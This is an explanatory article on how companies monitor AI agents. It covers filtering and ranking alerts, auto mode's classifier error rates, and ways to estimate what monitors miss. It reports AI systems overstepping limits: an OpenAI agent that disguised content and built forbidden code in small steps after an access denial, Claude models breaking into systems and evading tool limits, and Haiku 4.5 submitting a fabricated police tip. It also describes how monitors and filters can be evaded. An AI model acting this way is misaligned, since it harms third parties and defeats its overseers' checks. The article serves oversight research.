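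Reporting a bug takes time even after someone has confirmed it. Anthropic looks for an existing fix, writes a detailed report and contacts a maintainer who may not want more reports that week. It also has to keep the details secret while users remain exposed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical vulnerabilities from January 2027. If this replaces the usual 90 days, maintainers will have less time to prepare a patch before the details become public.

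How much repair work causes delays depends on who owns the code. The browser developer Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to companies fixing their own code. Open-source projects also vary. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down wanted time to design patches, but Stenberg says curl's fixes are usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

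AI can help by drafting repairs. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories in August. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that critical findings came with a draft patch that had already gone through a separate review. The same month, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for its models to organisations that help open-source projects find and fix flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. But any change to code can introduce a new bug, so a maintainer still has to decide whether a patch is safe, and automatic drafting turns some of the repair work into more checking.

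### Which of these limits apply to monitoring AI agents

The imaginary company faces the same limit on how many findings people can check, and its cases may be harder to check. A security firm can often confirm a vulnerability by making the program crash. No similar test shows whether an agent deleted a folder on purpose or by mistake, although a monitor can attach evidence so the reviewer can confirm the deletion happened.

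Reporting should be much easier for the company. It runs the agents itself, so a reviewer can stop one or remove its permissions without persuading a volunteer elsewhere. The main exception is when an agent damages someone else's system, because the company then has to tell the owner and may depend on them to repair it.

How long a repair takes depends on what went wrong. Restoring a deleted folder from a backup may take minutes, but changing the tendency that led the agent to delete it could require retraining the model, which might not work. But one change can also resolve many alerts. If 5,000 of the company's 9,000 correct alerts come from agents deleting files they didn't create, a single new restriction could prevent most of these deletions. Reviewers wouldn't need to read all 5,000 sessions, but they would need to notice that the sessions had a common cause.

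The company also keeps getting new cases, because its agents produce another million sessions every week. By contrast, Project Glasswing mostly finds flaws that have built up over years, and a patched flaw is normally gone for good, so maintainers could eventually catch up if they introduced new flaws slowly enough. If 9,000 of the company's sessions lead to correct alerts each week and people can handle only 1,000, the backlog will grow until the company changes how its agents behave or gives up on reviewing every alert.

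This problem arises only for misbehaviour that is fairly common. When the company looks just for sabotage, it gets only nine correct alerts a week, and false alarms are still what limits monitoring.

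## Filtering and ranking alerts before a person sees them

When false alarms limit what a company can catch, it can add an automatic step between the monitor and its reviewers. This step can discard alerts that look false, or rank alerts so that reviewers read the most important first. Its mistakes matter as much as the time it saves, because it affects which bad sessions go unread.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

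Suppose a monitor has recall r₁ and a false positive rate of f₁, and a second check examines only the sessions it flags. The second check keeps a share b of the true alerts and a share a of the false ones. For the whole cascade:

false positive rate = f₁ × a

recall = r₁ × b

Neither share can exceed 1, so a second stage can reduce false alarms but cannot raise recall. It cannot recover a bad session that the first stage misses, which is a reason to set a low threshold for flagging in the first stage.

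If a second stage keeps a fraction b of true alerts and a fraction a of false ones, the ratio of true to false alerts improves by a factor of b / a, whatever the base rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the imaginary company gets 10,009 alerts a week. A second stage that keeps 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones would leave about 1,008, including eight true ones, which almost fits the review budget of 1,000.

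### Two monitors that make the same mistakes

The share a is the second monitor's false positive rate on harmless sessions that the first monitor has already flagged. It may be higher than the second monitor's ordinary false positive rate, because those sessions may be hard for any monitor to classify correctly.

Suppose each monitor alone wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. If their errors are independent, the second will also flag 1% of the first one's 10,000 weekly false alerts, leaving 100. If it repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 5,000 remain, and if it repeats all of them, all 10,000 remain.

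AI models tend to repeat each other's errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a classifier and three AI models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against fixed criteria. On the errors the classifier was most confident about, the AI models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. Passing the classifier's uncertain cases to one of these models beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with ideal thresholds. It mainly saved money, since the AI models cost at least 16 times as much as the classifier.

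Adding more AI judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower equivalent number for its panel, whose best member did better alone than the panel did by voting.

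Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. These studies tested question answering and grading, so errors among monitors of AI agents could be more or less correlated.

### The two stages of Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user, is a cascade. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.

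| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of test cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage keeps about 5% of the false alerts (0.4 / 8.5) and 89% of the true alerts about overeager actions (83 / 93.4), so the ratio of true to false alerts improves about 19-fold. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, precision (the share of alerts that are true) would rise from 1% to 17%.

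The second pass removed 95% of the first one's false alarms, even though two passes by the same model might be expected to share most of their errors. Presumably many of these false alarms came from the instruction to block when in doubt, and the model could correct them once it could reason about them.

Reducing wrong blocks matters because an agent takes many actions. In a session with 100 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block eight or nine on average, while both stages together would block 0.4. The agent receives the reason for each block and usually retries in a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

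The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. If those 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would be 9% to 30%, compared with about 2% to 17% for the first stage. The two ranges overlap, but only the size of the increase is in doubt, because the second stage can release actions that the first has flagged but can't catch any that the first missed.

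Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may also be more likely to miss those.

### An independent test in which auto mode missed 81%

A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval: 74% to 87%). The researchers wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the instructions left open exactly what the agent could change, how widely or at what risk. The agents took 253 actions that changed something during these tasks.

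More than a third of the 253 actions were of kinds that auto mode allows without running the classifier. Among the 160 that the classifier checked, it blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, which is no better than chance. Changing the threshold wouldn't help with cases that the classifier can't tell apart.

The ambiguity of the tasks probably explains most of the gap. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own test, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Ji and colleagues' tasks concentrate on that weakness. Reasonable users could also disagree with the researchers about what an ambiguous instruction permits. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and don't see it as contradicting Anthropic's figure.

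Auto mode did much better on clearer cases, missing 11% of the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. Apollo Research also attacked it with artificial examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic reports that misses fell from 12% to 7% after it gave the classifier more information about the surrounding project. None of these figures is the miss rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often real instructions are ambiguous.

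### Ranking by probability and harm

A company can sort alerts instead of discarding them, so it doesn't need to set a threshold. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) proposes that security analysts start with the riskiest alert and work down the list until they run out of time.

Suppose reviewers can examine B alerts, each takes equally long, and reviewing a correct alert prevents the harm it warns of. The expected benefit of reviewing an alert is p × h, where p is the probability that the alert is correct and h is the harm. Reviewers should choose the B alerts with the highest p × h, because replacing any of them with an alert with a lower p × h would reduce the total expected benefit. If some alerts take longer to review, reviewers should rank them by p × h divided by review time.

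| What the alert reports | Probability | Harm if true | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deleted a test folder | 60% | 2 hours of work | 1.2 hours |
| Agent changed a live setting without permission | 20% | 50 hours | 10 hours |
| Agent sent customer data outside the company | 2% | 2,000 hours | 40 hours |

Sorting by probability alone would put these three in the opposite order.

The result depends heavily on small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate. If the alert about customer data is only 0.2% likely to be correct, its expected harm is four hours and it ranks below the alert about the changed setting. The company would need to have reviewed a few hundred similar alerts to tell 2% from 0.2%.

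Even a monitor that orders alerts correctly by probability can misorder them by expected harm. Suppose an overconfident monitor gives 90% to alerts that are correct half the time, and 10% to alerts that are correct 30% of the time. One alert of the first kind concerns ten hours of harm, and one of the second kind concerns 50. The monitor's probabilities give expected harms of nine hours and five, but the true values are five hours and 15, so a reviewer with time for one alert would pick the wrong one. If the monitor had instead doubled every true probability, the alerts would have stayed in the correct order.

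Severity scores cause a similar problem. When Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval, it graded harm from 0, for a fully reversible action on the user's own files, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Multiplying a probability by these scores would treat irreversible damage to a whole company as less than one and a half times as bad as deleting the rows. A company using the scores this way would first have to convert each one into an estimate of the damage.

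Severity levels are easier to use as fixed rules. Auto mode now has a category of actions its classifier should never approve, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company. A monitoring company could similarly send every alert in its top category to a person, however low a probability the monitor assigns it. That works only if the category is narrow enough for people to read every alert in it.

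### Merging alerts and quietening noisy rules

Reviewers can also save time by reading related alerts together. In Canale's simulated network, an analyst opens one file with all the alerts about a person, device or program from the past 24 hours. The software raises the risk score r of that person or device with each new signal, which has a weight w between 0 and 1:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, so several weak signs can add up to one strong alert. But the formula treats the signals as independent. A faulty rule that fires ten times with a weight of only 0.2 would produce a risk of 0.89. Canale therefore gives less weight to rules that fire often:

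w = s / (1 + f / 10)

Here, s is the signal's original score and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.02 if it fires 400 times.

Compared with a milder discount, this one cut false alarms from 290 a day to 30, and the system still found 62% of attacks. With false alarms limited to ten a day, the share of attacks found rose from 10% to 49%.

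Switching rules off reduced false alarms even more but missed some attacks. One set of detection rules raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Canale had the software learn which rules fired on which people and devices during harmless activity, then ignore those combinations. False alarms fell to 62 a day, while the share of attacks detected fell from 69% to 60%. Within the budget of ten, however, the rules detected 52% of attacks with these exceptions and none without them.

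Merging similar alerts can cause a reviewer to miss a serious one. If a reviewer opens a group of 200 alerts about deleted temporary folders, reads three and closes the group, they also dismiss any alert in which the agent deleted something important.

### AI models that sort code warnings

Static analysis is a good test of automatic filtering because researchers can check each warning against the code and count the real bugs a filter discards. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent, 328 of them false. Tencent's developers and reviewers had spent 10 to 20 minutes on each.

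The best method combined an AI model with an analysis of which paths through the program are possible. It removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings, depending on the model, but also lost 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Only asking a model whether each warning was real removed 26% to 52% of the false warnings and lost 16% to 38% of the real bugs.

With the model that filtered out the fewest real bugs, people would have about 112 warnings left to read, 92 of them real. They would save between 53 and 107 hours but never see 13 bugs, which is roughly four to eight hours saved per missed bug. That is worthwhile for bugs that take an hour to repair, but not for a flaw that exposes customers' payments.

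*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. All the filters in this table used GPT-5.5.

| Filter | False warnings removed (of 160) | Real bugs lost (of 40) | Warnings left to read | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 58 | 38% |
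| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 | 66 | 44% |
| BugLens, an earlier AI filter | 127 | 14 | 59 | 44% |
| Evident, which requires proof | 102 | 0 | 98 | 41% |

Telling Codex to be careful kept seven more real bugs and let through one more false warning, so it is an obvious thing to try, though Codex still discarded more than a quarter of the bugs. It is more worrying that precision, in the last column, was about the same for every filter. A developer reading the remaining warnings could not have told that one filter had discarded 18 real bugs and another none.

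Evident, Li and colleagues' own system, instead has the AI model write a small program that places the suspicious code in a realistic setting. A conventional analyzer then checks this program for all the values that the relevant inputs could take. This is necessary because one run can show that a bug is real, but dismissing a warning means ruling out every run that could trigger the bug. Evident discards the warning only if the analyzer rules out the error and further checks find no sign that the model's program has hidden it. Otherwise, it sends the warning to a person.

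When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the analyzer's results and let it make the final decision, it discarded four real bugs and removed four fewer false warnings than Evident. Evident also kept a warning about a real vulnerability that both an earlier AI filter and human reviewers had dismissed. It lost none of 40 bugs, but its true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%, and results could differ for other kinds of code.

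Filters can also look better in tests than they are. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) point out that models may have seen public test sets and their answers during training. On four sets that the researchers labelled themselves, the best model's F1 score for recognising false warnings ranged from 0.52 to 0.96. Having models debate or taking the most common of several answers mostly did not improve results, as one would expect if the answers share the same errors.

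### Evidence that is quick to check

A filter can also make the remaining alerts faster to judge. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI models write tests for risky code changes and looked for tests that passed on the old code but failed on the new. Such a failure shows that the program's behaviour has changed, and the programmer usually knows whether they meant to change it.

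Automatic checks first cut the number of results people had to examine by about 70%. The researchers then asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight of the 41 reports were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. About 80% of the reports were false alarms, far above Google's limit for code review, but engineers could dismiss one in a few minutes. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms took less than three hours to dismiss.

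Evidence of this kind can help AI reviewers too. In an October study, *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether weaker models can check patches written by stronger coding agents. Many of the patches looked right but left something out. One was supposed to make a program reject any value other than true or false. It compared the value with both, but Python treats 1 as equal to true, so the program still accepted 1. A reader could easily miss this error, but running a test reveals it at once.

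The researchers gave the reviewers either organised notes that nobody had checked or the results of the project's official tests. These are the results for two of the six reviewers on 122 patches:

| Reviewer and evidence | Defective patches caught | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchecked notes | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official test results | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, unchecked notes | 69% | 62% |
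| GPT-4.1, official test results | 100% | 0% |

The improvement is an upper limit on how much reliable evidence could help, because the official tests also determined which patches counted as defective. A reviewer only had to read the test result correctly. Someone checking new code normally has no such tests.

Guo and colleagues therefore had an AI model write tests, and kept only those that failed on the code before the patch. Of the patches that still failed their test, 82% were defective, compared with about 74% of all patches. Only 30% of the patches that passed were good, compared with about 26% of all patches. So a failing test was useful evidence of a defect, though weaker than it appears without the base rate, and a passing test was very little evidence that a patch was good.

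### When an AI reviewer may abstain

Automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 patches in Guo and colleagues' final test. The other 85 went to Llama 3.1 8B, which could accept a patch, reject it or mark it "uncertain". It marked 13 as uncertain and wrongly rejected 19 good patches. Together, the checks and the model gave a verdict on 89% of patches, and a third of those verdicts were wrong. They caught 76% of defective patches but rejected 66% of good ones. Some simpler methods made fewer errors among the patches they decided, but they left 25% to 66% of all patches undecided.

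Each abstention takes up some of the limited time people have for review, so abstaining is practical only when the AI has enough evidence to decide most cases. In another test, GPT-4.1 judged 61 correct patches using unchecked notes and abstained on 40. With official test results, it accepted all 61. If an AI reviewer at the imaginary company abstained as often as GPT-4.1 did with unchecked notes, about 6,600 of 10,000 false alerts would still go to people who can read only 1,000.

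Models may also abstain too rarely. Li and colleagues allowed Codex to abstain, but it did so on one warning in 200, or four when they told it to be careful. Those warnings were all real bugs, so abstaining was justified, but Codex discarded another 11 to 18 real bugs instead of abstaining on them.

### Whether filtering hides the misses

An obvious objection to automatic filtering is that people don't see the filter's mistakes. A human reviewer who dismisses a real alert has at least seen it, whereas an alert wrongly removed by a filter never reaches anyone, and the rest of the queue may look as good as before.

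In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it examined but dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Whether people would have seen those attacks without the filter depends on how many alerts they can review. Suppose the imaginary company adds a filter that removes 90% of false alerts and 40% of true ones.

| False positive rate before filtering | Alerts before | Alerts after | Bad sessions reviewed without the filter | Bad sessions reviewed with it |
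|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 1,005 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 105 | 8.9 | 5.4 |

In the first case, reviewers could read only a tenth of the alerts without a filter, so they never saw most of the bad sessions. Even this careless filter lets them see six times as many bad sessions. When reviewers can read the whole filtered queue, a filter helps as long as it keeps a larger share of true alerts than they could have read without it.

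In the second case, the company could already read almost everything, and the filter hides more than three bad sessions a week. The filter saves time, and reviewers might recognise more of the bad sessions in a queue where 5% of alerts are real. But they would have to recognise about 65% more to make up for the loss. The radiologists described earlier found only about 26% more of the cancers when half the cases had cancer than when cancer was rare.

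The table also doesn't show that a filter can hide one kind of misbehaviour permanently. If reviewers read a random tenth of alerts, they will see misbehaviour that triggers one alert a week after about ten weeks on average. If a filter always wrongly dismisses those alerts, reviewers will never see them. An agent or attacker that knows how the filter works could deliberately get its alerts dismissed. In Canale's simulation, the model dismissed more attacks when the attacker could write misleading explanations into the logs.

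Limiting which alerts the filter may dismiss reduces the risk of dismissing real attacks, but requiring high confidence isn't enough on its own. When Canale let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the alert was below the highest risk level, this recovered only a third of the attacks the model had been dismissing. A complete system did better by sending the riskiest alerts directly to people, bypassing the model. In three simulated networks, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts this way, and the model dismissed none of the remaining 25. In three new networks, it dismissed four attacks.

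To catch human mistakes, Tencent has a second person check any warning that a developer calls false. Having people check everything an AI filter dismisses would use up the reviewer time the filter saves, but they could check a small random sample. Even the kinds of session that the filter always dismisses would then have some chance of being read.

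## Estimating what a monitor misses when few cases are reviewed

People who read only alerts can work out a monitor's precision, because they see which alerts were correct, but not its recall. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the imaginary company's reviewers find about nine bad sessions a week among 1,009 alerts. Those nine could be 90% of all the bad sessions or 9% of them, and the queue would look the same. The company can't calculate its overall catch rate without knowing how many bad sessions are among the 998,991 that nobody opens.

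### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and checks each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. It then assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts people to suspicious cases.

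In five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own aims.

If the total was 30 million sessions, about one in 30,000 raised a moderate alert, or roughly seven alerts a day from 200,000 sessions. If the total was 90 million, the rate was one in 90,000, but the daily number of alerts was the same. At half an hour each, one person could read all seven in three and a half hours.

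The alert rate was one in 30,000, so the false positive rate can't be higher than about 0.003%, even if every alert was wrong. That is far lower than the rates of most monitors described earlier. But a monitor that missed almost everything would also raise few alerts. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI staff provoking misbehaviour to test the system, so ordinary work produced even fewer.

The absence of top-level alerts is just as hard to interpret. If the monitor gives each truly serious case the top rating with probability r, the chance that k such cases all escape it is (1 − r)^k. This table shows the largest k for which that chance is at least 5%:

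| Recall for the most serious cases | Cases that could have occurred without a top-level alert |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If the monitor had high recall, five months without such an alert would be very reassuring, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real, open-ended work.

### What employees' reports can show

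OpenAI has one check on recall. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported as a problem, and it found others that nobody had reported. IT Brief UK does not give the number of reports. At 95% confidence, the monitor's recall on the kind of problem employees report could still be as low as 74% if there were ten reports, but would be at least 97% if there were 100.

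Employees report only what they notice. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, both its user and a monitor can easily notice, but both may miss a subtle flaw that an agent plants. Facebook's count of the flaws its security tool missed has the same weakness, since it includes only those that somebody later found.

After an "Access is denied" error, an agent at OpenAI tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a forbidden piece of code in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI learned about this attempt, but the monitor and the user might both miss a more skilful one.

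OpenAI also tested the monitor on agents trying to sabotage code changes, and the monitor performed perfectly. But the company says the test was easier than real use in several ways.

### Reading unflagged sessions at random

The most direct way to estimate misses is to read a random sample of the sessions the monitor did not flag. If a share q of all unflagged sessions is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains no harmful sessions is (1 − q)^n. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a reviewer who reads n sessions and finds none harmful can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n.

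To show that fewer than one unflagged session in 100,000 is bad, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged sessions and find no bad ones. The imaginary company's reviewers can read 1,000 sessions a week, so this would take almost six years, even if they reviewed no alerts. The company could still be missing up to ten bad sessions a week while catching nine, so the review would show only that recall is at least 47%.

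The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad session they read. If they recognise half, they need to read 600,000.

Random review works much better for common misbehaviour. In the company's wider search for agents that overstep their instructions, 10,000 sessions a week are bad. With 90% recall, the monitor misses 1,000 of them, or about one in 990 unflagged sessions. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would contain about three of these misses. Finding exactly three would put recall between 76% and 98%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would rule out a monitor that misses half of the bad sessions.

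People may object to having their sessions read at random. OpenAI shows human reviewers only the interactions that look problematic, partly to protect employees' privacy. Random review would mean reading colleagues' ordinary work, nearly all of it harmless.

A random sample can also only be used to estimate misses among the sessions it was drawn from. Less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic is outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in unusual or local setups. Out of 30 million sessions, that could be up to 30,000 unmonitored ones. An agent in an unusual setup may have unusual permissions, so the company can't assume that these sessions are as safe as the rest.

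Anthropic had a problem of this kind in 2026, when it searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. The company discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, which even a perfectly accurate scan would not have found because those transcripts were never scanned.

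Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but a search with 47% recall would also find all four one time in 20. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incident. Even if people read a random 300,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside and found nothing, the rest could still include about 4,700 bad ones.

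### Sampling more heavily just below the threshold

If missed cases tend to have fairly high scores, a company can use its reviewers' time better by having them read a larger share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting what they find. If reviewers read one in 40 of the sessions in a score range, each bad session they find there counts as 40.

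Suppose 800 of the 1,000 missed sessions are among the 20,000 sessions that scored just below the threshold, and the other 200 are among the remaining 970,000. Reviewers read 500 sessions from each group.

| Scores | Unflagged sessions | Sessions read | Each bad session found counts as | Expected number found | Missed sessions this represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 500 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
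| Lower | 970,000 | 500 | 1,940 | 0.1 | 194 |

An ordinary random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain only one bad session on average. This sample contains about 20, which is enough to estimate that the monitor missed roughly 500 to 1,200 bad sessions in the first group.

The second row is the least reliable part of the estimate. About nine times in ten, reviewers will find no bad sessions among the lower scores and estimate that the monitor misses about 800 sessions. Otherwise they will usually find one, which raises the estimate by 1,940. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but the company has only one. If the reviewers find no bad sessions among the lower scores, they can conclude only that fewer than about 5,800 of those sessions are bad.

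This method therefore works best when the cases a monitor misses have scores just below the level for flagging. If an agent evades the monitor completely, its session gets a score of 1 and falls in the group that reviewers sample least. Reviewers still need to read some low-scoring sessions at random, because weighting cannot correct for missed cases in a group that nobody reads.

### Planting cases with known answers

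A company can avoid the problem of rarity by creating bad sessions itself and counting how many the monitor catches. In the test described at the beginning, Anthropic's supervisor flagged 91% of 187 artificial sessions. If those sessions were a fair sample of real attacks, the supervisor's true recall would be roughly 86% to 95%. A company could not estimate recall on rare sabotage this precisely by reading random sessions, even hundreds of thousands of them.

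Planted cases can also test the reviewers. If the company mixes them into ordinary traffic, it can directly measure what share of them the monitor and reviewers together catch. Reviewers must not know which sessions are artificial, and someone must stop them before they take real action on a planted case, such as shutting down a colleague's agent.

Realistic test cases are hard to make. Suppose 30% of real attacks are of a kind that the testers never thought of, and the monitor catches only 10% of those. If it catches 91% of the rest, its real recall is 67%, but the test still gives 91%. Adding more cases of the familiar kinds would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 67%.

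An AI monitor may also flag a planted session because of clues that it is artificial, such as odd file names or an implausible story. A monitor with aims that its developer did not intend could flag the obvious tests and let real sabotage through.

Evaluators sometimes instruct an agent to misbehave and check whether the monitor catches it, but the agent may notice that it is being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. An agent that suspects a test may refuse to take part, which leaves fewer cases to count. If it takes part but tries less hard to hide its misbehavior than it would in a real attack, the test will overstate recall.

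### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A company can use the same method, called capture–recapture, with two monitors. Suppose monitor A finds a bad sessions, monitor B finds b, and c of these are the same. If the monitors' successes are independent, B catches the same share of A's finds as of all bad sessions, so c / a = b / N, where N is the total number of bad sessions. Rearranging gives:

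N = a × b / c

Suppose reviewers confirm 60 bad sessions flagged by monitor A and 50 flagged by monitor B, with 40 flagged by both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Together, the monitors caught 70 different bad sessions, so they seem to have missed only five.

Now suppose another 25 bad sessions are of a kind that neither monitor can detect. The two lists stay the same, and so does the estimate of 75. But the real total is 100, and the monitors missed 30. Their combined recall is 70%, not the 93% the company would calculate.

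AI models often make the same mistakes, so two AI monitors will probably share some blind spots. The company could choose monitors that work differently, such as one that reads the agent's reasoning and another that sees only file changes. They would share fewer blind spots, but some sabotage might still leave no clear sign in either the reasoning or the files.

OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports is a version of this method, with employees as the second monitor. The monitor had flagged everything the employees reported, so b equals c and the formula gives N = a. This would mean that the monitor missed nothing, which OpenAI does not claim. The result is implausible because the cases that employees notice are also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

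The method also needs enough confirmed cases to compare. If sabotage happens once a year, the overlap will usually be zero or one, and the estimate will be useless.

### A false police tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding it.

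Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about a murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

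The case is an example of a miss that outside reports would not reveal. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. They called the delay "unacceptable".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives no reason for the delay. There may have been too few reviewers, no monitor may have been checking those test runs, or a monitor may have checked them and raised no alert because the model had not broken an explicit rule. More reviewers would have shortened the delay only if an alert had been waiting in a queue.

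Other automatic searches at Anthropic had narrower targets. After the break-ins, Anthropic scanned recent tests of unreleased models for cases in which a model had escaped its test environment or the environment was set up wrongly. This scan did not cover Haiku 4.5's false tip, because the model was already on sale and sending a tip through an ordinary form involves neither an escape nor a setup error. Such a search can find every case it targets and still miss other misbehaviour in the same transcripts.

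Anthropic published the case with others on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool. The company says the cases "identified to date" had minimal real-world effects, but this assessment does not cover cases it has not yet found.

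Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Planted cases could help to decide when the monitoring meets that standard. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of such actions, it would have to catch 59 planted ones in a row, or 299 for a limit of 1%. Both numbers hold only if the planted actions resemble what the next model does.

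### Why an estimate of recall goes out of date

Recall depends on the agent as well as the monitor, so it can fall when a company introduces a new agent and changes nothing else. AISI, which tests models before their release, found in December 2026 that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on this work (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

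One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning when they work on a hard problem. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down their reasoning. As 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A monitor like OpenAI's, which reads the agent's reasoning, has less evidence to work with if the agent can plan without writing.

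Newer models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though this was still hard for them in texts of tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models do this without instructions.

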